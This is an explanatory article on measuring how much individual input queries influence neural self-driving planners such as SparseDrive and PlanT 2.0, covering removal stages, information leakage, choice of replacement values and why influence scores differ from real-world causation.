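# Measuring which input queries influence a neural driving planner, and why influence is not responsibility

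## Planners that read the scene as queries, and what influence measures

The planner of a self-driving vehicle is the part of its software that outputs the path the vehicle should follow over the next few seconds. In many recent research systems, the planner is a neural network that receives the surroundings as a list of vectors called queries. Most queries represent one thing on or beside the road, such as a car, a pedestrian, or a stretch of lane. A query's influence is how far the planned path moves when that query is removed and the network is run again with everything else unchanged.

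Researchers use influence to explain why a vehicle braked or changed lane. The experiment is easy to run, but people can easily mistake its result, which describes how the network responds to an edited list of queries, for evidence of what on the street caused the manoeuvre. To tell the two apart, one needs to know something about where the list comes from and what the planner does with it.

### From camera images to a planned path

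SparseDrive is a typical planner of this kind. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained and tested it on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. It takes as input the pictures from six cameras around the vehicle. An image encoder first turns the pictures into feature maps, grids of numbers that summarise what each patch of a picture contains.

The detector then starts from 900 candidate boxes, placed where road users tended to be in the training data. Each candidate has a geometric part (eleven numbers for position, size, heading and velocity) and a feature vector for whatever else the network extracts about the object. Over six layers, the detector projects points around each box into the camera images, adds the image features it finds there to the vector, corrects the box and scores how likely it is to hold a car, a pedestrian or something else.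 Most candidates end up with low scores because a street has far fewer than 900 road users. A second branch with the same structure detects lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings, using 100 candidate lines of 20 points each. Each box or line, together with its vector, is one query.

The ego vehicle, meaning the one being driven, also has a query. Its own cameras cannot see it, so Sun and colleagues fill its query vector with an average of the front camera's coarsest feature map. They chose this map because it can still contain information about obstacles that the detector misses. As a result, some information about the car ahead reaches the planner without passing through that car's query. For the ego vehicle's speed, they use the network's own estimate from the previous frame, because the recorded speed would give the planner part of the answer.

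The network then connects the queries through attention. In each attention step, it compares one query's vector with the others', turns each comparison into a weight, and adds the weighted sum of the others' contents to the first query. The network learns how to make these comparisons, so training determines how much queries exchange with one another. SparseDrive runs three such steps: the first links each road user and the ego vehicle to its own recent past, the second links them to one another, and the third links them to the map.

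The planner outputs 18 candidate paths from the ego vector, six for each of the commands "turn left", "turn right" and "go straight". Each path consists of six waypoints over three seconds. The network also predicts the paths of surrounding road users. The current command narrows the 18 candidates to six, a collision check sets the score of any candidate that runs into a predicted path to zero, and the planner picks the candidate with the highest remaining score. When Sun and colleagues switched the check off, the collision rate of the planned paths rose from 0.08% to 0.12%. With the check on but only one candidate, the rate was 0.25%. A road user's query can therefore change the plan either by altering the ego vector through attention or by causing the collision check to rule out a candidate.

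SparseDrive learns all this by imitation. The network receives a recorded scene and outputs a path, and training adjusts the network until its paths resemble the ones the recorded driver took. (With six candidate paths, training corrects only the one closest to the recording and teaches the network to score that one highest.) The recording doesn't include the driver's reasons. If drivers in the data slowed down wherever a certain kind of roadside object stood, a network that slows down for the object will match the recordings about as well as one that slows down for whatever the drivers were reacting to. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural weakness of planners trained by imitation. A learned dependence on something that accompanied the expert's action without causing it is called a shortcut.

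Other planners, such as *DriveTransformer* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2025), divide the scene in much the same way. DriveTransformer has agent queries for moving objects, map queries for lanes and traffic signs, and a single ego query for the vehicle's own behaviour, initialised from the vehicle's internal signals. At every layer, all three kinds exchange information with one another, with the camera images and with stored queries from earlier frames. There is no finished list of detections between perception and planning that an experimenter could edit, so removing one query is less clearly defined than it is for SparseDrive.

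*Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) classes query-based planners as earlier work, alongside newer systems built on language models, but queries also appear in those newer systems. *ColaVLA* (2025), a planner built around a vision-language model, starts from 900 object queries and 300 lane queries and keeps only the most useful ones. *SparseWorld* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how road users and map elements will develop, and its planner uses the forecast. *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) instead compresses the whole scene into a handful of learned queries, none of which corresponds to a particular car. One can still delete such a query and measure how the plan changes, but the change can't be traced to a specific object.

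### A planner that starts from object boxes

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) plans from a list of objects instead of camera images. It was built for the driving simulator CARLA, which supplies the true position of every nearby object. Each object is represented as a box with a heading, a speed and a class: vehicle, emergency vehicle, pedestrian, static obstacle, stop sign or traffic light. A linear layer for that class converts the box into a vector. Three more vectors describe the route ahead, the speed limit and the road layout. The object list covers 100 metres ahead and 50 metres behind, but it includes pedestrians only while they are moving, and traffic lights only when they are red or yellow and apply to the ego vehicle.

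PlanT 2.0 also has a different teacher. It learns from about 500,000 samples to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with full access to the simulator. PlanT 2.0 outputs eight waypoints a quarter of a second apart, which determine the speed, and 20 points a metre apart along the path, which determine the steering.

Gerstenecker and colleagues deliberately leave the ego vehicle's current speed out of the input. In preliminary trials, adding it did more harm than good, which they attribute to causal confusion, an imitator's tendency to rely on a by-product of the expert's behaviour. A braking car is usually already slow, so low speed correlates with braking in the data even though it is no reason to brake.

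PlanT 2.0 drives fairly well on short routes but much worse on long ones. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 150-metre routes, it scores 92.4 and its teacher scores 97.0. On the official CARLA validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres, it scores 28.6 and its teacher 61.6 (on a differently normalised scale).

This design makes influence easier to measure because each object is an entry in a list, so deleting a car takes one edit. Deleting the same car from six camera images would mean repainting the street behind it in each view that shows it, and Gerstenecker and colleagues chose object inputs largely to avoid that kind of work. Unlike a real vehicle, PlanT 2.0 never misses or misplaces an object, and the researchers leave open how far findings about it carry over to planners that work from sensors.

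### The definition, and what people want from it

Let Q be the set of queries, e the ego state (the vehicle's own speed, acceleration and recent motion, so far as the planner receives them) and f the planner. The influence of query i is then

r_i = ‖ f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e) ‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two planned paths, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in every coordinate of every waypoint. If removing a car shifts each of SparseDrive's six waypoints by one metre, the car's influence is √6, or about 2.4 metres. If the plan does not change, the influence is zero.

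Guo and colleagues use the same formula but call the quantity "reliance". Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) measure much the same thing in *Attention Is Not Relevance* and call it "relevance". That word is better kept for whether the real object could or should affect the driving, regardless of how the network responds to it, because a planner can respond strongly to an irrelevant object and not at all to a relevant one.

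The procedure needs one run on the full list and one more for each query. Guo and colleagues avoid most of this computation on SparseDrive by computing the camera features, the detections and the map once and storing them. They then set the feature vector of one detected road user to zeros and rerun only the planning part, which works from the 50 most confident detections. The phrase "Q without i" doesn't specify what should replace the missing query, and zeros are one of several options.

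An influence score can help explain a manoeuvre after the fact, for example by showing an engineer which of the forty objects in view the plan depended on when the vehicle stopped suddenly. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez name a second use, allocating computing power, since a vehicle could spend more of its detection and tracking effort on the objects likely to affect its driving. Refaat and colleagues ranked road users for a similar purpose. For this second use, a score that takes dozens of extra planner runs would arrive too late to save any work, so the vehicle needs an estimate of influence that takes little computation.

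The third purpose is auditing. A company or regulator may be unable or unwilling to retrain a finished planner but still want to know whether it depends on things it should not. Removal requires only forward runs of the existing network, which is why Guo and colleagues could build their audit, CADET, on it. Unlike an explanation, an audit also needs a second source of information about which dependences are improper, because r_i does not distinguish a good reason to brake from a bad one.

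### From grey squares to missing cars

Measuring influence by removing part of the input predates query-based planners. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier had located the object it named or was relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and when a ball in the picture was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car with lettering on it, the lettering produced the strongest response in the inner layer they were watching, but the answer depended most on the wheel. The part of a picture that most strongly activates an inner layer can therefore differ from the part that most affects the output, and only the removal experiment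 measures the effect on the output.

Kim and Canny (2017) applied the method to driving in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Their network predicted a steering angle from camera images, using attention to weight regions of each image. They grouped the highly weighted regions into blobs, zeroed the attention weights of one blob at a time, and checked whether the steering angle changed. If it did not, they removed the blob from the map they showed to the user.

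A blob is a region that may cover half a van and some hedge. With object lists, researchers can instead remove one object at a time. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did this with PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed each object within the planner's range in turn, recorded how the planned speed and path changed, and judged attention weights against these changes.

### A toy planner

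Real planners have millions of parameters, so nobody can check by hand why a score came out as it did. A toy planner can be checked by hand. It does not use the ego state, and it outputs only a speed, which is the lowest of 15 m/s and the caps that some of the queries present set. Influence is then the difference in speed before and after a removal.

The planner is run on four scenes. Scene A has a slow car with a cap of 9 m/s and a mailbox with a cap of 12 m/s. The mailbox cap is a shortcut. Suppose that mailboxes in the training data stood mostly on streets where drivers were going slowly anyway. (Guo and colleagues planted a mailbox shortcut in an artificial planner of their own so that they would know where the flaw was.) Scene B has two pedestrians in the road, each with a cap of 0. Scene C has only the mailbox. Scene D has a child, for whom the planner sets no cap.

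| Scene | Speed with all queries (m/s) | Query removed | Speed after removal (m/s) | Influence (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | slow car | 12 | 3 |
| A | 9 | mailbox | 9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | first pedestrian | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | second pedestrian | 0 | 0 |
| C | 12 | mailbox | 15 | 3 |
| D | 15 | child | 15 | 0 |

The arithmetic is right and the numbers look odd. Later sections explain them.

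## Where the object is removed: world, image or query

Influence is defined by deleting one query from the planner's list. Before the planner receives that list, other drivers have already reacted to the car, the cameras have recorded it, and the detector has turned it into a box and a vector. An experimenter can remove the car from the world, the images or the list of queries. Later steps then run again without the car, but earlier steps, and any results the experimenter stores and reuses, keep any effects the car had on them. Experiments described as "removing the car" can therefore give quite different numbers.

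### Taking a car out of the world

The earliest place to remove an object is the world itself, which in practice means a simulator. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that answers questions such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" by rerunning a simulated drive with one thing changed. A language model chooses the change. The command "remove" deletes a vehicle from the start of the simulation, and "whatif" keeps the vehicle but makes it do something else from a given moment on. Every vehicle then plans afresh in the altered traffic, using search algorithms rather than neural networks. The road and the rules by which the vehicles drive stay fixed.

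In one of the ten test scenarios, a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle and slows down to turn right, and the ego vehicle moves to the left lane. Without the other car, the ego vehicle stays in its lane, which shows that the lane change depended on that car. With the other car present, the ego vehicle does better on safety, separation and efficiency when it changes lanes than when the simulator forces it to keep its lane.

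In another scenario, the ego vehicle approaches a junction where a building hides a vehicle from view. A car on the priority road stops for no visible reason, which implies that something behind the building is in its way, so the ego vehicle stops too. Deleting the hidden vehicle from the world would remove the other car's reason to stop, and with it the ego vehicle's. A camera-based planner has no query for a vehicle that no camera can see, so single removal can't assign the hidden vehicle any influence. It would assign all of the influence to the visible car, which is only evidence that the hidden vehicle is there.

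The reliability of these reruns depends on the quality of the simulated drivers, and they still require choosing the right thing to change. In the scenarios with hidden vehicles, the language models in AXIS either missed the hidden cause or treated every other vehicle as hidden. In Gyevnár and colleagues' worked example, the model looks up that a third vehicle was yielding and concludes, without removing it, that it had no influence. AXIS scored higher for correctness than the same language models without a simulator, but another language model assigned the scores, and the comparison used the best-scoring of up to ten rounds of AXIS explanations.

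Reruns are also hard to score. After a few seconds the ego vehicle is somewhere else on the road, so comparing its path with the original waypoint by waypoint means little. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues instead check whether the manoeuvre happens at all, in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). To explain a lane change, for example, their system, CEMA, rolls the simulation back to a moment before it and runs it forward many times, drawing the vehicles' behaviour from a probabilistic model. For each run it records whether the ego vehicle changed lanes and what the other vehicles did, such as their average acceleration. It then fits a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict the lane change from the other vehicles' behaviour, and ranks causes by the classifier's weights.

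CEMA doesn't remove any cars, so it can identify a cause that removal can't isolate, such as the other car's slowing down rather than its presence. But the weights are correlations, and the simulated drivers also react to the ego vehicle, so some of the correlation can reflect the lane change's effect on their behaviour.

### Freezing the scene

The influence formula compares two plans made at the same instant, so the scene has to be frozen. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez do this with PlanT, using the traffic simulator SUMO to move the surrounding vehicles and removing objects from a single snapshot. The planner runs again after each removal, but the other vehicles don't react. If a van has broken down and three cars have stopped behind it, the cars are still standing there after the van is removed. The experiment therefore measures the planner's immediate response to a scene without the van, even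 when that scene could hardly have come about without one.

PlanT gets its object list directly from the simulator, so deleting a car from the snapshot and deleting it from the list are the same edit. The deletion happens before any attention step, so no other vector in the network contains information from the car yet. The remaining traces are in the list's other entries, such as the low speeds of the cars behind the van. The ego vehicle's low speed would be another trace, but Gerstenecker and colleagues left it out of PlanT 2.0's input.

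For a planner that works from cameras, one removes the car from the image. In a simulator, one can delete the car and render the frozen scene again. With recorded drives, an image editor has to paint over the car with plausible background (inpainting). The image encoder, detector and planner then all run again, so the result describes the whole system, not just the planner. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this with Alpamayo 1, a driving model built around a vision-language model, and gives it one still image from the front camera with the other cameras blanked out. This keeps the car from reappearing in a side camera or an earlier frame, but the model has to plan from far less information than it would get on the road.

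Some planners generate their path with random draws, so two runs on identical pictures can differ. The random seed must therefore also stay fixed, or part of the measured change would come from the draw. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which compares the plans of several such planners on original and edited inputs, uses the same seed for both runs of a pair.

Guo and colleagues remove the object at the latest stage, zeroing one road user's vector in SparseDrive just before planning. This measures how much the planning module relies on that vector when all its other inputs come from a scene that contains the road user.

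### One lead vehicle in SparseDrive

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car, and an experimenter zeroes that car's vector just before planning. Sun and colleagues describe SparseDrive in enough detail to list the places in the model that information about the car has reached by then. The right-hand column gives the state of each place after the edit, as far as the description by Guo and colleagues shows it.

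| Where the car has left a trace | How it got there | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Its own feature vector | sampling from the camera images, over six detector layers | zero |
| Its own box | the detector's estimate of position, size, heading and velocity | probably still there |
| Other road users' vectors | attention among candidates in five of the six detector layers | still there |
| Lane and boundary vectors | sampling from the same images, including places where the car covers the markings | still there |
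| The ego query's features | the average of the front camera's coarsest feature map | still there |
| The ego query's speed | the previous frame's estimate, low if the ego vehicle has slowed behind the car | depends on what the reset covers |
| The planner's memory | stored vectors from three earlier frames | empty |
| The detector's memory | 600 candidates carried over from the previous frame | effects remain in the stored detections |

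SparseDrive stores an object's vector and its box separately and passes both to the planner. Guo and colleagues write that they zero the vector, but they don't mention the box. If the box stays, the planner still has an entry with the car's position and speed but no other information about it. The network may still predict a path for this entry. The collision check uses the two most confident predicted paths of each road user, so it could reject a plan because it would hit a car that the experimenter believes is gone.

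Information about the lead car is harder to remove from the other road users' vectors. The first detector layer processes each candidate separately, but in each of the five later layers every candidate takes in information from the others, so a cyclist's vector may hold something about the lead car before planning begins. There may also be near-duplicates of the lead car among the candidates. Training matches each real object to one of the 900 candidates and teaches the rest to score low, but a candidate close to the car samples much the same pixels. The planning part attends to the 50 highest-scoring candidates even when the street has fewer than 50 road users, so these may well include a second, weaker description of the lead car.

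The planner's memory could undo the edit. If the experimenter zeroes only the current vector, the attention step that links each road user to its own past can fill the car's entry again. Guo and colleagues prevent this by emptying the memory at every frame, which also makes the frames independent of one another. But the planner normally drives with its memory, and history evidently affects its plans. When Sun and colleagues trained a version of SparseDrive without this attention step, the average distance between planned and recorded paths rose from 0.61 to 0.77 metres. Influence scores from isolated frames may therefore not hold for continuous driving, which Guo and colleagues leave to future work.

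Sun and colleagues also trained a version in which the ego query starts from random values and its box parameters are set to zero. The average error rose only to 0.63 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.11%. The averaged image and the ego box therefore add little on average. This is weak evidence about an individual frame with a large car straight ahead, and a network trained without this information will have learned to get it elsewhere.

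DriveTransformer gives information even more ways to bypass a removed query, because its queries read from the camera images and the stored queries at every layer. If an experimenter zeroes a car's query between two layers, the next layer can restore part of it from either source. Jia and colleagues trained a version in which the ego, agent and map queries exchange nothing with one another. On ten test routes, its driving score was 52.4, against 60.5 for the full design, and it completed two routes successfully instead of three. A planner of this kind can apparently get most of what it needs from images and stored queries. The result doesn't show how much the full version relies on them, because the reduced version had to learn to drive without the exchange. The version without camera attention scored 8.4, but that doesn't isolate the effect of the ego query's direct view of the images, since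 the object queries had lost the cameras too.

### Which way the traces push the score

Researchers call this survival of information leakage. Let q be the car's query and z all the traces of the car elsewhere in the planner's input. Two quantities then need to be kept apart:

r_query = ‖ f(q, z) − f(no q, z) ‖

r_full = ‖ f(q, z) − f(no q, no z) ‖

Deleting the query measures r_query, not r_full, which is how much the plan depends on information about the car by any route.

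r_query will usually be the smaller one. Suppose the toy planner's scene contains only the slow car, whose query caps the speed at 9 m/s, and the ego query carries a blurred trace of the car that caps it at 10 m/s. With both present, the speed is 9 m/s. Removing the car's query raises it to 10 m/s, an influence of 1 m/s. Removing both the query and the trace raises it to 15 m/s, an influence of 6 m/s. The planner depends heavily on the car, but removing the query alone reveals little of that dependence because the trace still caps the speed at 10 m/s.

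There is no reason to expect leakage to shrink every score by the same factor, so it could change the ranking. The front camera's average contains more information about a lorry straight ahead than about a pedestrian at the edge of the picture, and none about a car approaching from behind. A road user in dense traffic also has more neighbours whose vectors can hold information about it than one on an empty road. Leakage therefore tends to lower scores most for large, central road users that interact with many others, and these are often the ones that matter. A low score for the lead vehicle is therefore weak evidence that the planner ignores it.

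The bias reverses when deleting the query but leaving the object's trace in the image changes the plan more than removing both would. Suppose the toy planner has learned to stop whenever the image shows something large ahead that has no box. This is plausible, since Sun and colleagues chose the averaged image partly to cover obstacles the detector misses. Deleting the slow car's query now leaves a large shape without a box, so the speed drops from 9 to 0 m/s. The influence is 9 m/s, whereas full removal gives 6 m/s. The planner has also braked because a slow car's query was deleted, but the score alone would not reveal this odd response because it is a distance and has no sign.

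A milder version can occur without such a rule. If the car ahead is accelerating away, its query gives the planner that information, while the averaged image mainly shows a car close by. Removing only the query may then slow the plan more than removing the car completely would. In general, leakage lowers influence when the trace supports the same plan as the query, and can raise influence when the planner needs the query to interpret the trace.

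### When the edit reaches the neighbours

Editing the image removes most of these traces, at least for one frame, but it can change things that should stay the same. An image encoder computes the features at one point from a whole area of pixels, so painting over a van alters the features of the cyclist beside it. The cyclist is also affected in SparseDrive's detector, where its candidate no longer receives information from the van's candidate. The cyclist's box may shift or its score may drop, and a candidate previously ranked fifty-first may move into the planner's list.

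Occlusion makes this worse. If the van hid half of the cyclist, the image editor must either generate the hidden half or paint empty road in its place, so the detector receives either a clearer cyclist or a stranger one. The plan then changes partly because the van is gone and partly because the cyclist looks different, but the experimenter attributes the whole change to the van. All of this can happen in Sun and colleagues' architecture, but neither they nor Guo and colleagues measured the size of the effect.

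An experimenter can check for this disturbance by comparing the detections before and after the edit. If the neighbours' boxes and scores have barely changed, the van is the more likely source of the change in the plan, though the neighbours' vectors may still differ. If they have changed, the experimenter can rerun the planning part with the neighbours' original boxes and vectors, the van's entry deleted, and the ego query from the edited image. That run removes the disturbance, but it also restores any information about the van that the neighbours' vectors held.

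## What replaces the removed query

An experimenter who removes a car at the query stage must choose what the planner receives in its place. Guo and colleagues define removal as replacing the query with an average query or with a null token, a vector meant to represent "nothing here". But when they audit SparseDrive, they replace the car's vector with zeros. They report no comparison of the three replacements, although a car's measured influence can depend on which one is used.

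A removed query needs a replacement because most models can't run with an input missing. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 published explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes an input, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it turns the measurements into a score for each input. The definition of influence used here settles the second choice (the planned path) and the third (removing one query at a time) but leaves the first open. To remove an input, the 26 methods replace it with zeros, default values, a blurred version, content from a generative model or values drawn from data, or they use separate models trained without it. The three choices are independent, so two methods that differ only in the replacement can give different scores.

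Most of these options fit one formula:

r_i = ‖ f(Q, e) − average over q′ of f(Q with q′ in place of query i, e) ‖

The experimenter picks the distribution that the replacement query q′ is drawn from. That distribution can consist of a single fixed vector, such as zeros or the mean query. Deleting the query instead uses no replacement and shortens the list of queries, which planners built on attention can usually handle.

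### One car, seven scores

The toy planner illustrates the differences. In this example, each query is a single number, its speed cap, and the scene contains only the slow car, whose cap is 9 m/s. Three other scenes each contain one car, with caps of 6, 12 and 24 m/s. The toy planner never exceeds 15 m/s, so its speeds in those scenes are 6, 12 and 15 m/s.

| What stands in the slow car's place | Speed (m/s) | Influence (m/s) |
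|---|---|---|
| nothing (entry deleted) | 15 | 6 |
| zero | 0 | 9 |
| the mean cap, 14 | 14 | 5 |
| each of the three other caps in turn, influences averaged | 6, 12, 15 | 4 |
| each of the three other caps in turn, speeds averaged first | 11 | 2 |
| the constant that would change the other three speeds least, 12 | 12 | 3 |
| the same car driving slightly faster, cap 10 | 10 | 1 |

Zero gives the highest score because the toy planner uses a cap of 0 to represent a pedestrian in the road. The experimenter meant to remove a car but has replaced it with a pedestrian. A similar error can occur with any list of physical quantities. If positions are measured from the ego vehicle, a box full of zeros describes a stationary object of no size at the ego vehicle's position. Zeros in a learned feature vector have no such clear meaning, and the planner's response to them is whatever training happened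 to produce.

The mean has a different weakness, since it may not match any real input. No car in the example has a cap of 14, and the average of a cyclist's vector and a lorry's vector may resemble nothing the detector outputs. A query from another scene is real, but the experimenter has to decide which queries qualify. The twelfth entry in one scene does not correspond to the twelfth entry in the next, so "a typical value for this input" could mean any road user, any car, or any of SparseDrive's 900 candidates, most of which are background. A borrowed car also keeps its old position, which may be inside another vehicle in the new scene.

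The two rows that use the other caps in turn differ only in the order of averaging. The formula above averages the plans first. Guo and colleagues describe an option for suppressing a query that does the same, replacing the query with a set of typical vectors and averaging the resulting plans. When the plans are whole paths, averaging them first can hide large differences between them. If one replacement makes the planner pass an obstacle on the left and another makes it pass on the right, the average path goes straight into the obstacle.

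The last row measures the effect of changing an attribute of the car instead of deleting the car. A planner might respond strongly to a car and hardly at all to a small change in its speed, so a score from a changed attribute doesn't belong in the same ranking as scores from deletions.

### What zeros do inside attention

Attention also handles a query replaced with zeros differently from a deleted one. For example, a single attention step without bias terms (constants the network adds regardless of input) might have two tokens, the vectors that attention works on. The first has a score of 2 and a value of 10, and the second has a score of 0 and a value of 4. Attention raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 1, and divides each result by their total to get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The output is the weighted sum of the values, about 9.28.

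| Edit to the first token | Its weight | Weight of the second token | Output | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.88 | 0.12 | 9.28 | |
| masked before the weights are computed | none | 1 | 4 | 5.28 |
| vector set to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 7.28 |
| only its weight set to zero | 0 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 8.81 |

Masking the token before the weights are computed has the same effect as deleting it. The second token gets all the attention, and the output is 4. Zeroing the token's vector makes both its score and its value 0. The exponential of its score is then 1, the same as the second token's, so the zeroed token still gets half the attention but adds nothing to the output, which falls to 2. In the last row, the experimenter sets the token's weight to zero after the weights are computed and doesn't rescale the other weight, so most of the output disappears.

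How much this matters depends on the other tokens. With 49 copies of the second token instead of one, the two influence values are much closer, at 0.79 for deletion and 0.87 for zeroing. But if the only other token has a score of −2, the zeroed token receives 88% of the attention. Zeroing therefore disturbs the result most when the planner would otherwise give little attention to the remaining tokens.

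In real planners with bias terms, a zeroed vector still produces its own score and value. In SparseDrive, the box probably survives the edit and may also affect the comparison. Each attention step also adds content from other entries to the zeroed entry, and later steps can pass that content on. A mask prevents this only if the experimenter applies it at every step.

SparseDrive also has something close to a ready-made null token. On a quiet street, many of the 50 candidates in its planning part represent no road user, so it has been trained on plenty of entries that mean "nothing here". An experimenter could replace the removed car with one of these entries, using both its vector and its box. Guo and colleagues report no such test, so we don't know how much of their scores comes from the zeros.

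### The object's absence and the planner's surprise

When any replacement differs from the training data, the change in the plan reflects both the missing object and the network's reaction to an unfamiliar input. Researchers who study image classifiers call this distortion missingness bias.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two parts deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the original value's information about the current input. Spoofing is the effect of the information that the replacement gives the network instead. The replacement can make the network treat the input as a different input, as when the toy planner stops for a cap of 0. It can also contradict the rest of the input and push the network into a state that never occurred in training.

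Their remedy is to search for the replacement that does the least damage. Written for a planner, the learned constant is

a* = the vector a that minimises the average, over many scenes, of ‖ f(Q, e) − f(Q with a in place of query i, e) ‖

Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds the best constant, which is the one that produces the smallest average change. No replacement chosen without looking at the scene can do better, because a random replacement's average change is the average over the constants it draws from, and none of those constants beats the best one. Zeros, the mean and the best constant all contain no information about the current scene, so any change that zeros or the mean produce beyond the best constant's must come from spoofing.

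Li and Janson measured this on GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated parts of the network one at a time and recorded how much its predictions changed. For the median part, the learned constant changed predictions 11.1% as much as zeros did, 17.7% as much as a value from another sentence and 33.0% as much as the mean. By their argument, nearly nine tenths of the change from zeroing a typical part was due to spoofing.

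They also compared each ranking with one obtained by swapping in a value from the same sentence with other names, a careful replacement that keeps most of the input intact. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the learned constant, about 0.83 for the mean and for values from other sentences, and 0.59 for zeros. Zeros therefore gave a noticeably different order as well as larger numbers. These results come from one task on one small language model, and the experiment ablated internal parts of the model instead of objects in a list. The percentages can't be carried over to SparseDrive, but the results are a good reason to distrust scores based only on zeros.

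In a driving planner, the learned constant only makes sense over many scenes, because for a single frame the least damaging replacement is the original query, which gives every object an influence of zero. It also measures something different from deletion. In the toy example, the best constant was 12, a car of medium speed, which is a sensible guess when all one knows is that some car is there. Deletion gives 15, the speed on an empty road. The learned constant removes the information about what the car is doing, while deletion removes the car itself. Deletion is therefore the one to use for finding out whether the vehicle would have braked if the car hadn't been there.

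The effect of deleting an object depends on how the planner's designers built its input list. PlanT 2.0's list leaves out green lights and standing pedestrians, so deleting a red light produces exactly the list for a green one. Deleting a crossing pedestrian produces the same list as if the pedestrian had stopped in the road, which the planner can't distinguish from an empty road. Both edited lists are of a kind that occurs in ordinary driving, so deletion is a much safer edit here than substituting zeros is in SparseDrive.

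### Drawing from all scenes or only from similar ones

An experimenter who draws replacements from data can take them from all scenes (marginal replacement) or only from scenes that match the rest of the current one (conditional replacement). Researchers disagree about which is right, and the choice affects whether an audit can find shortcuts.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal replacement using the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Suppose x₁ = 1 means the light is red, x₂ = 1 means a car is standing at the stop line, and an output of 1 means the planner decides to brake. The planner uses only the light, and in the current scene both inputs are 1.

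With marginal replacement, half of the replacement lights are red, so the average output falls from 1 to 1/2 and the light's influence is 1/2. Replacing the car changes nothing, so its influence is 0, which is correct. With conditional replacement, the experimenter draws lights only from scenes with a car at the line, where the light is always red. The output stays at 1, so the light's influence is 0 even though it is the only thing the planner uses.

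Janzing and colleagues apply Shapley values to the example, averaging each input's effect over all orders in which the inputs could be added. Conditional replacement gives the light and the car 1/4 each, so the car gets credit for a decision it did not affect. Marginal replacement gives the light 1/2 and the car 0.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the program. The light and the car may be connected on the street, but only the numbers cause the output. An experimenter who sets one number by hand breaks its connection with the others, so the replacement should not depend on them. Choosing it requires no knowledge of how traffic works. SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, had started from the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue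 that the marginal version is the right quantity to compute.

Covert and colleagues, two of whom introduced SHAP, argue instead that conditional replacement is the only choice consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and they prove that it allows scores to be read as amounts of information. On this reading, the result for the light makes sense, because the light adds no information once one knows that a car is standing at the line. But that is a fact about the data, whereas influence is meant to describe what a particular network does with its inputs. For that purpose, the argument by Janzing and colleagues is better.

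However, marginal replacement produces scenes that never occur in the example's data, with a green light and a car standing at the line. This is harmless for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ because the formula defines the output for those scenes. But a trained network could equally well have learned to brake for the red light, for the car, for either, or only for both together. All four rules fit the data perfectly and differ only in scenes that have a red light or a standing car but not both.

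An audit for shortcuts therefore has to use unfamiliar inputs, because a shortcut can be detected only when objects that usually appear together are separated. The auditor can choose which unfamiliar inputs to use. A car stalled at a green light is rare in recorded drives but possible, and a good planner should cope with it. The detector would hardly ever output a vector of zeros in place of a car, so a strange response to one is little evidence of how the vehicle would behave on the road.

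### When zeroing and editing disagree

In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tried both zeros and changed attributes as replacements on one planner, DriveInsight, which drives in the CARLA simulator. DriveInsight combines camera and lidar data into a map of features seen from above. It also receives the route, a more distant target point, the vehicle's speed and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator.

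They first set whole groups of inputs to zero, one group at a time, and let the planner drive. Its driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, was 95.30 with all inputs present. It fell to 20.64 without the route, 32.64 without the target point and 49.74 without the traffic lights.

They then edited inputs instead of zeroing them. When they changed a green light to red, the vehicle braked before the stop line. This shows that the planner responds to the colour in the right direction, which the drop to 49.74 does not show. When they changed the reported speed to 10 m/s, the planned waypoints spread out and the vehicle accelerated, but it still steered around obstacles. When they changed the speed to 0, the vehicle crept forward as if it were just setting off, so for speed a zero means "standing still" and not "unknown".

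The results of editing are harder to reconcile with those of zeroing, which suggest that the route and the target point are each essential. Changing only one of them had no significant effect on where the vehicle went, but when Li and colleagues changed both together, the vehicle followed the new route and target point, even towards the edge of the road.

Part of the drop may come from the zeros themselves. Alternatively, the planner may discount a route that contradicts the target point but drive badly when it has only one of the two. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, partly because the zeroing results are scores over complete drives, while the editing results are descriptions of what the vehicle did.

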